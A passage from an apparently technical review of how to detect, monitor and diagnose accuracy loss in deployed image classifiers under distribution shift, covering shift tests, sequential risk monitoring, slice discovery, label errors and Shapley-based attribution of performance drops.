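That is 19 percentage points with 100 images, 1.9 with 10,000 and 0.19 with a million. A hospital that tests a large archive could therefore get an alarm for a change too small to affect its patients.

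Rabanser and colleagues found a shift even in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open and centred. The difference was statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes) but harmless. Their tests also detected a shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, when the source showed one side of each object and the target showed the other. The classifier was still just as accurate on the target.

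A shift can even raise accuracy. In the earlier scanner example, the model is more accurate on images from scanner A, so if A's share grows from 90% to 95%, overall accuracy rises from 93% to 94%. A test with enough images will still detect the shift.

To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This takes few labels, but the model may be much less accurate on these images than on the target as a whole, because they have changed most.

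### Large shifts at two hospitals

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, show that the size of a shift can be a poor indicator of its harm. They tested PathGen-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images, on the Camelyon17 tumour patches, which it had not been trained on. The reference data came from three hospitals that use the same scanner, and the target data came from two hospitals with other scanners.

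Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each target hospital, with tumour in half of the patches. They measured each batch's distance from the reference and divided it by the distance for an ordinary reference batch. The table uses the Mahalanobis distance, one of their four measures.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift, relative to an ordinary batch | about 130 times | about 270 times |
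| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

By this measure, hospital 5 had the larger shift, but the model did slightly better there than on the reference images. All four measures detected large shifts at both hospitals, so none would have shown which hospital had the problem.

The confidence index in the last row did show it. If p is the probability of tumour that the model gives a patch, then:

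index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

The index is 1 when every prediction is certain and 0 when every prediction is 50%. It needs no labels. At hospital 4, many predictions moved towards 50%, and the index fell along with the AUC. A second version of the index, based on entropy, gave the same result.

With two classes, this index equals twice the average confidence minus 1. Average confidence at hospital 4 therefore fell by only about three percentage points, while the AUC fell by about 0.25. The label-free estimators based on average confidence would have predicted a small loss of accuracy. The fall in confidence was a useful sign here that performance had dropped, but not of how much. The evidence is also limited because the 40 batches come from only two hospitals.

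### Testing the error rate continuously

If true labels arrive later, for example from biopsies, a team can test the error rate directly. But repeating an ordinary test every week will probably raise a false alarm within a year. If each test has a 5% chance of one, 52 independent tests have a 93% chance of at least one. Dividing the 5% among all the tests avoids this, but it makes real losses harder to detect.

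Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a sequential test, which remains valid however often the team looks at the results. The team first chooses how large an increase in error it will tolerate. The test raises an alarm when:

lower limit on target error > upper limit on source error + tolerance

Suppose the model has an error rate of 8% on 1,000 source images. Allowing about 2.5 points for chance gives an upper limit of 10.5% on the source error. If the team tolerates an increase of five points, the alarm sounds once the lower limit on the target error exceeds 15.5%. The team recalculates that lower limit as labels arrive, using a formula that accounts for the repeated checks.

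If the error never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the team chose in advance. The guarantee requires independent images and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. It holds for any kind of shift, including changes in the labelling rule. If the team labels only some images, it must choose them at random.

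Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the distortions they applied, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though a person would arguably find it the mildest. In a second experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets omit the correct label too often.

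When the target keeps changing, the test tracks the average error since deployment, which can delay an alarm. Suppose the error is 8% for the first 1,000 labelled images and then jumps to 28%. The average reaches 15.5% only after another 600 images. If the error had stayed at 8% for 10,000 images, it would take another 6,000. The alarm comes later still, because the lower limit is below the average.

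One remedy is to start a new test at every image and raise an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee, since false alarms will eventually happen, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ images, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. With δ = 0.1%, the average wait is at least 1,000 images. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method for detecting such changes, with a shorter expected delay when the loss is larger.

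### Approving a model without target labels

A sequential test can raise no alarm either because accuracy is fine or because there are too few labels to show a loss. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a filter that uses unlabelled target images and approves a model only when there is strong evidence that its accuracy hasn't fallen by more than a chosen margin.

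The filter fits a logistic regression on a separate set of labelled source images. The regression uses signals such as the model's confidence and the entropy of its outputs to estimate the probability that each prediction is right. Averaging these probabilities gives an estimated accuracy for the source test set and another for the target, and a non-inferiority test compares the two.

Suppose the estimates are 91% and 89%, and the margin is five points. If the samples are large enough to rule out a drop of more than 3.5 points, the result is "suitable". With smaller samples, a drop of six points might still be plausible, and the result would be "inconclusive". An inconclusive result doesn't mean the model has become worse.

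The filter limits the probability of approving a model whose accuracy has fallen too far, but only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the target. If they overstate target accuracy by four points, the true accuracy in the example is 85%, and the model has lost six points rather than two. More unlabelled images won't correct this error and will make the filter more likely to approve the model.

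If the target consists of subgroups already present in the source, a team can calibrate the estimates for each subgroup. Otherwise, Pouget and colleagues recommend regular quality checks and a stricter margin. Their filter often worked well in 29,000 experiments on three WILDS datasets, and on FMoW satellite images it detected every performance loss of more than 3%. This is encouraging for changes of year and region, but it doesn't show that the filter would detect errors a model makes confidently because it relies on a shortcut.

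### Models that adapt during use

Some deployed models keep adjusting their parameters to unlabelled target images, a practice called test-time adaptation. This can restore some of the lost accuracy, but it can also ruin the model, which may then assign every image to one class. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extended the sequential test to such models and replaced the target labels with the model's uncertainty (1 minus its confidence).

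The team sets an uncertainty threshold using labelled source images. For classification errors, the method then rests on the following lower limit:

target error ≥ share of uncertain target images − share of source images that are uncertain but right

If 30% of target images score above the threshold, and 5% of source images score above it but are classified correctly, the target error is at least 25%. The full method also accounts for chance variation.

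This limit holds only under the assumption that the share of uncertain but correct predictions grows from source to target by no more than the share of confident errors on the target. Suppose blur makes the model unsure about many images it still classifies correctly, so that 15% of target images are uncertain but right and 2% are confidently wrong. The true error is then 30 − 15 + 2 = 17%, well below the supposed minimum of 25%. When the assumption holds, the method limits the probability of a false alarm, as the test with labels does. But the team needs target labels to check the assumption.

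Confident errors don't break the assumption. They are simply missing from the lower limit, so the alarm may stay silent while they accumulate.

In tests with several adaptation methods, the alarm sounded within 25 steps under the heaviest noise on ImageNet photographs. It also detected the loss on Yearbook, a collection of school portraits whose target data come from later years. It correctly did not sound on satellite images, where the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance. When Schirmer and colleagues made a model collapse to a single class, the alarm sounded soon afterwards. The assumption usually held for adapting models, apart from small violations early on, but under heavy noise it failed throughout for a model that did not adapt. Schirmer and colleagues warn that the detection delay may be too long where a late alarm is harmful.

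### Predicting failure image by image

A team may also want to know which individual predictions are likely to be wrong, so that a person can review those images. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) identifies such predictions for CLIP and similar models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal features as a large number of simpler ones, only a few of which are active for any given image. Some of these simpler features correspond to recognisable things, such as a monarch butterfly or a pool table.

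FailSAE has 49,152 such features. For each image, it keeps the 300 most active and passes them to a small network, which predicts one of four outcomes: CLIP is right, or it is wrong on a clean, corrupted or deliberately attacked image. When CLIP was wrong, fewer of the most active features were specific to one class, and more were ambiguous or related to style.

Ma and colleagues trained FailSAE on clean and altered images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each altered image had been changed by an attack or by one of four corruptions (speckle noise, blur, spatter and changed colour saturation). They tested it on other images from the same datasets, altered in a similar way. They did not test it on natural shifts, such as a new hospital or camera location, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

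On the altered and clean test images, the AUC for separating errors from correct predictions was 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet. The best competing method scored 0.917, 0.806 and 0.776. The two groups still overlap a lot on ImageNet, where a threshold that correctly classifies 95% of one group misclassifies about 65% of the other. For a larger CLIP model and for SigLIP, the ImageNet AUC was only about 0.71.

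Such scores can help staff decide which images to review first. But the reviewed images are not a random sample, because the method selects those the model most likely got wrong. Accuracy calculated from them alone would make the model look worse than it is.

### What a few labels buy

A random sample of labelled target images gives an accuracy estimate with a known margin of error. For n images, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by about:

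1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

At an accuracy of about 85%, the label budgets are:

| Labelled images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 49 | ±10 points |
| 196 | ±5 points |
| 1,225 | ±2 points |
| 4,898 | ±1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A sample of 196 labeled images will usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, but not one from 87% to 85%. These figures apply to overall accuracy. If 2% of patients have a disease, 196 random images will include only about four from patients who have it, far too few to estimate how many sick patients the model misses.

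Prediction-powered inference can narrow the interval without more labels. A second model labels a large number of target images, and the team uses the few true labels to correct the result:

estimated error = error according to the second model, on unlabelled images + (true error − error according to the second model), on labelled images

Suppose a second model disagrees with the deployed model on 12% of 10,000 unlabelled images. On 200 labelled images, the deployed model makes 30 errors (15%), but the two models disagree on only 22 (11%). Disagreement therefore underestimates the error rate by four percentage points on the labelled images, and the corrected estimate for the unlabelled images is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%.

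The interval narrows because the labels are now needed only to measure the second model's mistakes in detecting errors. Suppose the second model missed ten errors in these 200 images and flagged two correct predictions as errors. The margin is then ±3.4 points, compared with ±4.9 from the 200 labels alone. Without the second model, the team would need about 420 labels for the same precision. The labelled and unlabelled images must be random samples from the same target.

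A poor second model doesn't bias the estimate, but it can widen the interval. If that model had been wrong about errors on 20% of the labelled images, with the same four-point difference, the margin would have been about ±6.2 points. To prevent this, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) weights the second model's labels and sets the weight from earlier data. With a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the true labels.

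Zhang and colleagues combine this estimate with the sequential test. The limit on false alarms still holds, whatever the quality of the second model. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the test that used only the labels. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm, but its assumption is hardest to satisfy when the monitored model doesn't adapt, as was the case here.

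The second model shortened the delay from 200 labelled images to 160. The gain depends on how good that model is. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a question-answering model, replacing the weakest of five labelling models with the strongest moved the average alarm up from step 509 to step 450.

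## On which kinds of image does the model fail?

Once a team has labelled target images, it can look for error slices, which are groups of images that share a describable property and on which the model errs unusually often. If the team recorded the property, such as the scanner used, it only has to compare error rates between scanners. Slice discovery tools search for properties that nobody recorded, such as a chest tube in an X-ray. In tests on photographs and medical data, the better tools found between a third and a half of the slices researchers had planted. The tools also report false slices, because a group did badly by chance or its labels are wrong.

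### Clustering the errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. CLIP converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. It does the same for text, so a photograph of a snowy road ends up close to the phrase "snowy road". Medical images need a similar model trained on scans and their reports.
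2. A clustering algorithm groups images that look alike and also have similar labels and similar predictions from the tested model.
3. For each cluster, the method searches thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what sets the cluster apart from the rest of its class.

Ordinary clustering would put all dogs on snow together, whether or not the model recognised them. Domino instead scores how well an image fits a cluster as:

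fit = cluster size × P(embedding) × P(label)^γ × P(prediction)^γ

The three probabilities describe how common such an embedding, label and prediction are within the cluster. Suppose the model classified an X-ray of a collapsed lung as healthy, and its embedding fits two clusters of the same size equally well. In both, 90% of the images have the label "collapsed lung", but the model predicts "healthy" for 80% of the first cluster and 10% of the second. With γ = 1, the label and prediction terms are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The X-ray therefore belongs to the first cluster with a probability of 0.72/0.81, or 89%. With γ = 0, labels and predictions have no effect, and the probability is 50%. A very high γ would group errors of the same type even if the images had nothing else in common.

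To describe a cluster, Domino takes its average embedding, subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, and picks the phrase that scores highest against the result. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, the average dog image might be (0.8, 0.1), the average image in the cluster (0.8, 0.5), the phrase "dog" (0.9, 0.1), and the phrase "snow" (0.1, 0.9). Without the subtraction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the cluster a score of 0.77 with "dog" and 0.53 with "snow", so the description would be "dog". Subtracting the average dog image leaves (0, 0.4), which scores 0.04 with "dog" and 0.36 with "snow", so the description becomes "snow".

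Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried using the tested model's internal features instead of CLIP's. On photographs, this lowered the share of correct images among the top ten in a slice by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a shortcut, presumably because its features then encode the shortcut.

### One direction per class

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings rather than clustering them. For each class, the classifier separates the images that the model got right from those it got wrong. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. To name this direction, the method compares a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", with more specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". It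 picks the caption whose added detail points most strongly towards the hard images.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on a model that sorts faces into young and old. In the model's training data, most of the old faces were men and most of the young ones were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the method flagged as errors. In another experiment, they used the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, each with five subtypes, and removed most training images of one subtype per class. The method ranked five captions for each class, and the caption naming the reduced subtype came first for 80% of the classes. Random guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time.

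If the linear classifier can't predict the model's mistakes on held-out images, those mistakes have no simple common feature in CLIP's embeddings. But the classifier learns only one direction per class, which works poorly when a class has several separate problems. If a model fails on black dogs and on dogs under water, a single direction has to combine the two, while Domino can put each in its own cluster.

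### Starting from a hypothesis

Other tools start with a possible description and check whether the model does badly on matching images. HiBug2, for example, attaches tags to objects and searches for combinations of tags where the model makes many errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that tags lose the relations between objects. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" don't record which of the two is hiding the other.

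Such relations matter in object detection, where a model draws a box around each object, and in segmentation. A street photograph may contain ten cars and the model may miss only one, so a description of the whole photograph gives little information about the missed car. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the clustering approach but embeds each error separately, together with a region around it twice as large. In one example, a detector mistakes three barrels for a car. The wider view shows that the barrels are in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the error.

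GH-ESD tests written hypotheses on individual objects:

1. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions that could cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground".
2. A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the team's images. A language model then looks for recurring properties in these descriptions and turns them into further hypotheses.
3. For each hypothesis and each object or error region, a vision-language model answers whether the region matches. The method uses the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no" to calculate a match score between 0 and 1.
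4. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the match score rises.

The match score is e^yes / (e^yes + e^no), so raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give 0.88. In step 4, the method sorts all regions with a score above 0.5, moves a window along them and fits a line to the errors within each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than two percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the match score.

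"Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" failed because the error rate showed no consistent trend. "Cars occluded severely by trees" gave no result because too few images matched it.

Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark, GESD, from more than 12,000 images. They collected the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, and three researchers used these errors to define 42 slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. The table gives results for the 21 detection slices. Precision at 10 is the share of a slice's ten best-matching regions that really belong to it.

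| Measure | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Precision at 10, false detections | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Precision at 10, missed objects | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Number of slices reported | 3,666 | 102 |
| Share of reported slices that match a true one | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Share of true slices found | 0.71 | 0.90 |

On the 21 segmentation slices, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.805. Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. For detection, hypotheses from general knowledge alone gave a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn from the images.

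The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect. Zhang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong predictions outside the 42 slices with the correct answers. A real model also makes scattered errors, which a tool could mistake for a slice. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged whether reported slices matched true ones.

The evidence that the slices help repair a model is also weaker than it looks. After GH-ESD found that a detector often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector with more weight on such images. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. But the weighted run used a learning rate five times as high, which may account for some of the difference.

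### How many planted slices do the tools find?

Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers usually test methods for finding them on weaknesses they have created deliberately. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they created a weak slice, or group of examples, by making a subtype rare in training, linking a property to the label, or giving a subtype many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, Domino's first description named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice, and at least one of its first ten did so in 49% to 57%.

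For slices caused by a linked property, the much simpler method of sorting images only by label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering. For example, if a model relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be in patients without a tube, so the missed cases are close to the slice.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, planted one to three slices in each model. They trained networks to find squares in simple drawings and gave wrong labels to every training image of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. The networks then failed on almost exactly those kinds of drawing. The researchers also repeated the experiment with COCO photographs. The table gives the share of planted slices that each tool found, including their own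 tool, PlaneSpot.

| Tool | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The tools did worse on photographs than on drawings, even though the standard was lower. On drawings, a tool had to cover 80% of a slice with groups that were at least 80% pure, while on photographs both thresholds were 50%. The tools also found a smaller share of the slices when a model had several, often because they merged two slices into one. Narrow slices, such as elephants with people, were harder to find than broad ones, such as zebras.

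On drawings, at most 9% of the groups a tool reported were false, excluding tests in which it found no planted slice. Plumb and colleagues couldn't measure this on photographs, where a group outside the planted slices may be a real but unknown weakness. They also chose each tool's settings using practice models with known slices, which a team with a real model can't do.

### What people conclude from a slice

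A cluster of images is useful only if someone can tell what its images have in common and whether the model does worse on all such images. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in COCO photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the network seemed to fail. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of errors, and the students didn't know which.

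The researchers then collected up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for the object. They found too few matching images to check 44 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
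| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Significantly more images matched the description in both tools' groups than in the random errors, but only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct descriptions. PlaneSpot had found more planted slices than Domino, so a tool's success at finding planted slices may not predict how well it helps people understand natural errors.

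Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group of images looked consistent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model recognises 90% of the zebras photographed with people, and the tool returns only the 10% that the model misses. A user who sees only these images may conclude that the model always fails on zebras photographed with people.

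People also interpret the same group differently. The three students who saw each group all agreed on its meaning in only 25% of cases, for example when the group showed broccoli on pizza. In 30% of cases, all three gave different descriptions. A team can therefore ask several people to describe each group, then test every description on images that the tool didn't select.

### Explanation maps

Many teams inspect individual errors with an explanation map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these maps reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of the youngest patients and trained a network to predict age group. When they added the tag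 to other X-rays, most predictions changed to the youngest group, which confirmed that the network relied on the tag. For comparison, they used a network trained on X-rays without the tag.

On X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps mostly highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But the clean network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the maps reliably showed it. The maps also can't highlight the tag if a user looks only at X-rays without it.

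The study also covered two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the predictions. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

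| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered participants' rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but participants didn't clearly reject it. They clearly rejected it only when they had a warning and saw TCAV results, which require someone to name the suspected concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of whether some explanation methods can detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

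Maps can still help a team decide what to test. If several maps highlight a tag, the team can add the tag to some images and remove it from others to see whether the predictions change. Some diagnostic agents now run this kind of experiment automatically.

### Slices that appear by chance

A search through many groups will find some with high error rates even if the model has no particular weakness. Suppose its true error rate is 10% on every kind of image, and a tool examines 1,000 random groups of 20 images. The average group contains two errors. The probability that a group contains at least five is:

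1 − P(0 to 4 errors out of 20) = 1 − 0.957 = 4.3%

About 43 of the 1,000 groups will therefore have an error rate of 25% or more by chance. Each can look convincing, because people are good at finding something that 20 pictures have in common. The problem is worse with tools that use the errors to form the groups, since they can collect the errors and leave out similar images that the model got right.

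Dividing a 5% risk of a false alarm among all the tests, as in monitoring, leaves 0.005% for each of the 1,000 groups, so a group of 20 images needs at least ten errors to be flagged. The tests would then miss most real slices. If the model's true error rate on a kind of image is 30%, a group of 20 has only a 5% chance of reaching ten errors.

Testing the candidates on new images works better. The team writes a description of each candidate, collects 100 new images that match it, and keeps the description if the model gets at least 20 wrong. A group with a true error rate of 30% has a 76% chance of containing at least five errors and so becoming a candidate. If it does, it has a 99% chance of passing this second test. A description on which the model's true error rate is only 10% passes about 0.2% of the time, so the probability that any of the 43 chance findings passes is only about 8%.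 The main drawback is that the team has to find and label 100 new images for every candidate.

GH-ESD's trend test can also produce chance findings because it uses the steepest slope among many windows. Zhang and colleagues give five regions as an example of a minimum window size. If five regions have match scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and only the last is an error, the slope is 2, ten times the required value. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation over windows of several sizes, with a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the reported slices. They report that the results remained stable, which is reassuring, but the benchmark contains few of the scattered errors that cause such findings.

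A slice that passes these tests may still matter little if such images are rare in the target. Finding the slice also doesn't explain why the model fails on it. If the model fails on foggy images, for example, those images may also come from an older camera, which could be the cause.

### When the label is wrong

Wrong labels can mislead a team that looks for a model's real weaknesses in images that several models get wrong. Such shared failures look less like bad luck, but a wrong label also makes every model that recognises the object appear to fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often this happens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It used a new relabelling in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and counted an original label as wrong if nothing in the image matched it.

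By this standard, 11.1% of all labels were wrong. Among the images that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified, 28% had wrong labels. A set of 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels all misclassified the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could correctly name a different object and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object.

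Wrong labels become concentrated because correctly labelled images quickly drop out of the selection as models get them right. Based on Guo's figures, about 21% of wrongly labelled images were misclassified by all 66 networks, compared with about 1.6% of correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter selection halved the number of images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

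An older relabelling of ImageNet gives a higher figure, 69%, for the same images, although the two relabellings disagree on 14% of all images about whether the label is right. On ImageNet-V2, 67% of the 726 images that all 66 networks missed had wrong labels. In CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of labels are wrong, but seven of the 13 images left by the strictest selection were mislabelled. Guo's study is a preprint by a single author who has not yet released the code, but the pattern appears on all three datasets.

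Label errors can distort the results of every diagnostic method above. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled target images, 50 of them with wrong labels. The model misclassifies 76 of the other 950, and its predictions differ from 40 of the 50 wrong labels. About a third of its 116 apparent errors are therefore label errors. If the team keeps only the apparent errors that several other models share, 15 of the 76 real errors and 30 of the 40 label errors might remain, so two thirds of the "hard" images would be mislabelled.

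If annotators often confuse two similar species, the mislabelled images will look alike. A slice discovery tool can then find a consistent group with an accurate description and an error rate that stays high on new images labelled by the same annotators. The team may conclude that the model can't recognise the species and retrain it with more weight on these images, which would teach it the wrong labels. Concept shift has a similar effect. If a new hospital labels pneumonia by a looser rule, models trained under the old rule will all fail on the same borderline X-rays.

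The team should therefore check the labels in a slice before looking for a weakness in the model. Vision-language models cannot yet reliably replace people for this check. Guo tested two recent ones on images from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an older network misclassified. A human annotator found 14 wrong labels among 140 images, and the two models jointly identified only one of them. This 10% error rate is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole, perhaps because people had checked the photographs before ImageNet-A's release.

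The annotators should also recheck images that the model got right, without seeing its predictions. If they recheck only its failures, corrections can only raise its measured accuracy. Guo showed how large this bias can be on ImageNet-Hard, another set of images chosen because a model failed on them. When he accepted the new labels in addition to the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only objects that were really in the image, and left out images with no ImageNet object, it rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter scoring, the model lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes because it had named objects that weren't there.

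Some images remain difficult after such a check. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings confirmed that the labelled object was the only one present. Thirty-six other models reached 44% accuracy on these images, compared with 22% on the unchecked set.

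## How much of a drop does each change account for?

A team with labelled images from both source and target can measure the drop in accuracy and divide it among named changes, such as a new scanner and new annotators. This is called performance attribution, and it requires estimating how accurate the model would be if only some of the changes had happened. In tests on images, attribution methods usually identified the changes that researchers had made on purpose, but few tests have checked whether the methods assign the right share of the drop to each change. The estimates become unreliable when source and target images have little in common, and they also depend on the team's assumptions about how images and labels are produced.

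### Changes that don't matter and changes that interact

Two settings usually differ in many ways, and many of the differences don't affect the model. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied a network that predicts gender from a photograph of a face. They used an image generator to produce target sets of faces in which lipstick and slightly open mouths appeared at different rates. Accuracy fell by up to six points, and their method attributed most of the loss to lipstick.

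A second classifier could predict both attributes from the network's features, with an AUC of 0.968 for lipstick and 0.927 for an open mouth. But in the source data, lipstick was strongly correlated with gender (−0.84) and an open mouth was not (−0.04), so an open mouth was of little use for predicting gender. A test for shift could detect both changes, although only the change in lipstick did much harm to performance.

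The loss from one change can also depend on which others have happened. For example, the open mouths accounted for a slightly larger loss when the use of lipstick changed as well.

### Dividing a joint loss

Suppose a tumour classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 at its old hospital and 0.70 at a new one, where both the scanner and the annotators are different. Assume for now that the team also knows the accuracy with only one of these changes:

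| | Old annotation | New annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Old acquisition | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| New acquisition | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The new acquisition alone lowers performance by 0.10, and the new annotation alone lowers it by 0.04. The total drop is 0.20, so the remaining 0.06 appears only when both change. This could happen if the new annotators count more borderline cases as tumours and the new scanner makes those same cases hard to recognise.

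The cost of each change depends on which comes first:

- **Acquisition first:** accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with the new acquisition, then to 0.70 with the new annotation. Each change costs 0.10.
- **Annotation first:** accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.86 with the new annotation, then to 0.70 with the new acquisition. Annotation costs 0.04 and acquisition costs 0.16.

Zhang and colleagues average each change's share of the loss over the possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, used in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. Acquisition accounts for (0.10 + 0.16)/2 = 0.13 of the loss and annotation for (0.10 + 0.04)/2 = 0.07, which add up to the full 0.20. The method splits the joint loss of 0.06 equally by convention, not because of any measurement.

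For any number of changes, the rule is:

share of a change = average over all orders of (performance just after the change − performance just before it)

In this formula, a negative share is a loss of accuracy and a positive share is a gain. A change that never affects performance, whatever else has changed, gets a share of zero. Swapping source and target reverses the sign of every share without changing its size.

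The calculation needs the model's performance for every combination of changes. Two changes have four combinations, three have eight and ten have 1,024. For long lists of changes, Zhang and colleagues use approximations that don't require calculating performance for every combination.

### Estimating the missing combinations

The team can measure the accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70 directly, but it has no images for the other two cells of the table. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing accuracies with a causal graph and importance weights.

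A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. It divides the data distribution into mechanisms, each describing how one variable arises from its direct causes. If annotators label images by looking at them, the simplest graph has one arrow, from image to label. Its two mechanisms are P(X), the distribution of images, and P(Y|X), how labels depend on images. The combination "new acquisition, old annotation" takes P(X) from the target and P(Y|X) from the source.

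No such dataset exists, but the team can reweight its labelled source images to imitate one:

1. It pools equal numbers of source and target images and trains a classifier to predict from the image alone whether it came from the target.
2. It trains another classifier to predict the same thing from the image and its label together.
3. For each source image, the weight for the changed mix is the probability of "target" divided by the probability of "source", according to the image-only classifier.
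4. The weight for the changed relation is the same ratio from the classifier that also uses the label, divided by the ratio from the image-only classifier.
5. The team multiplies the weights of the mechanisms that should change and calculates the model's weighted accuracy on the source images.

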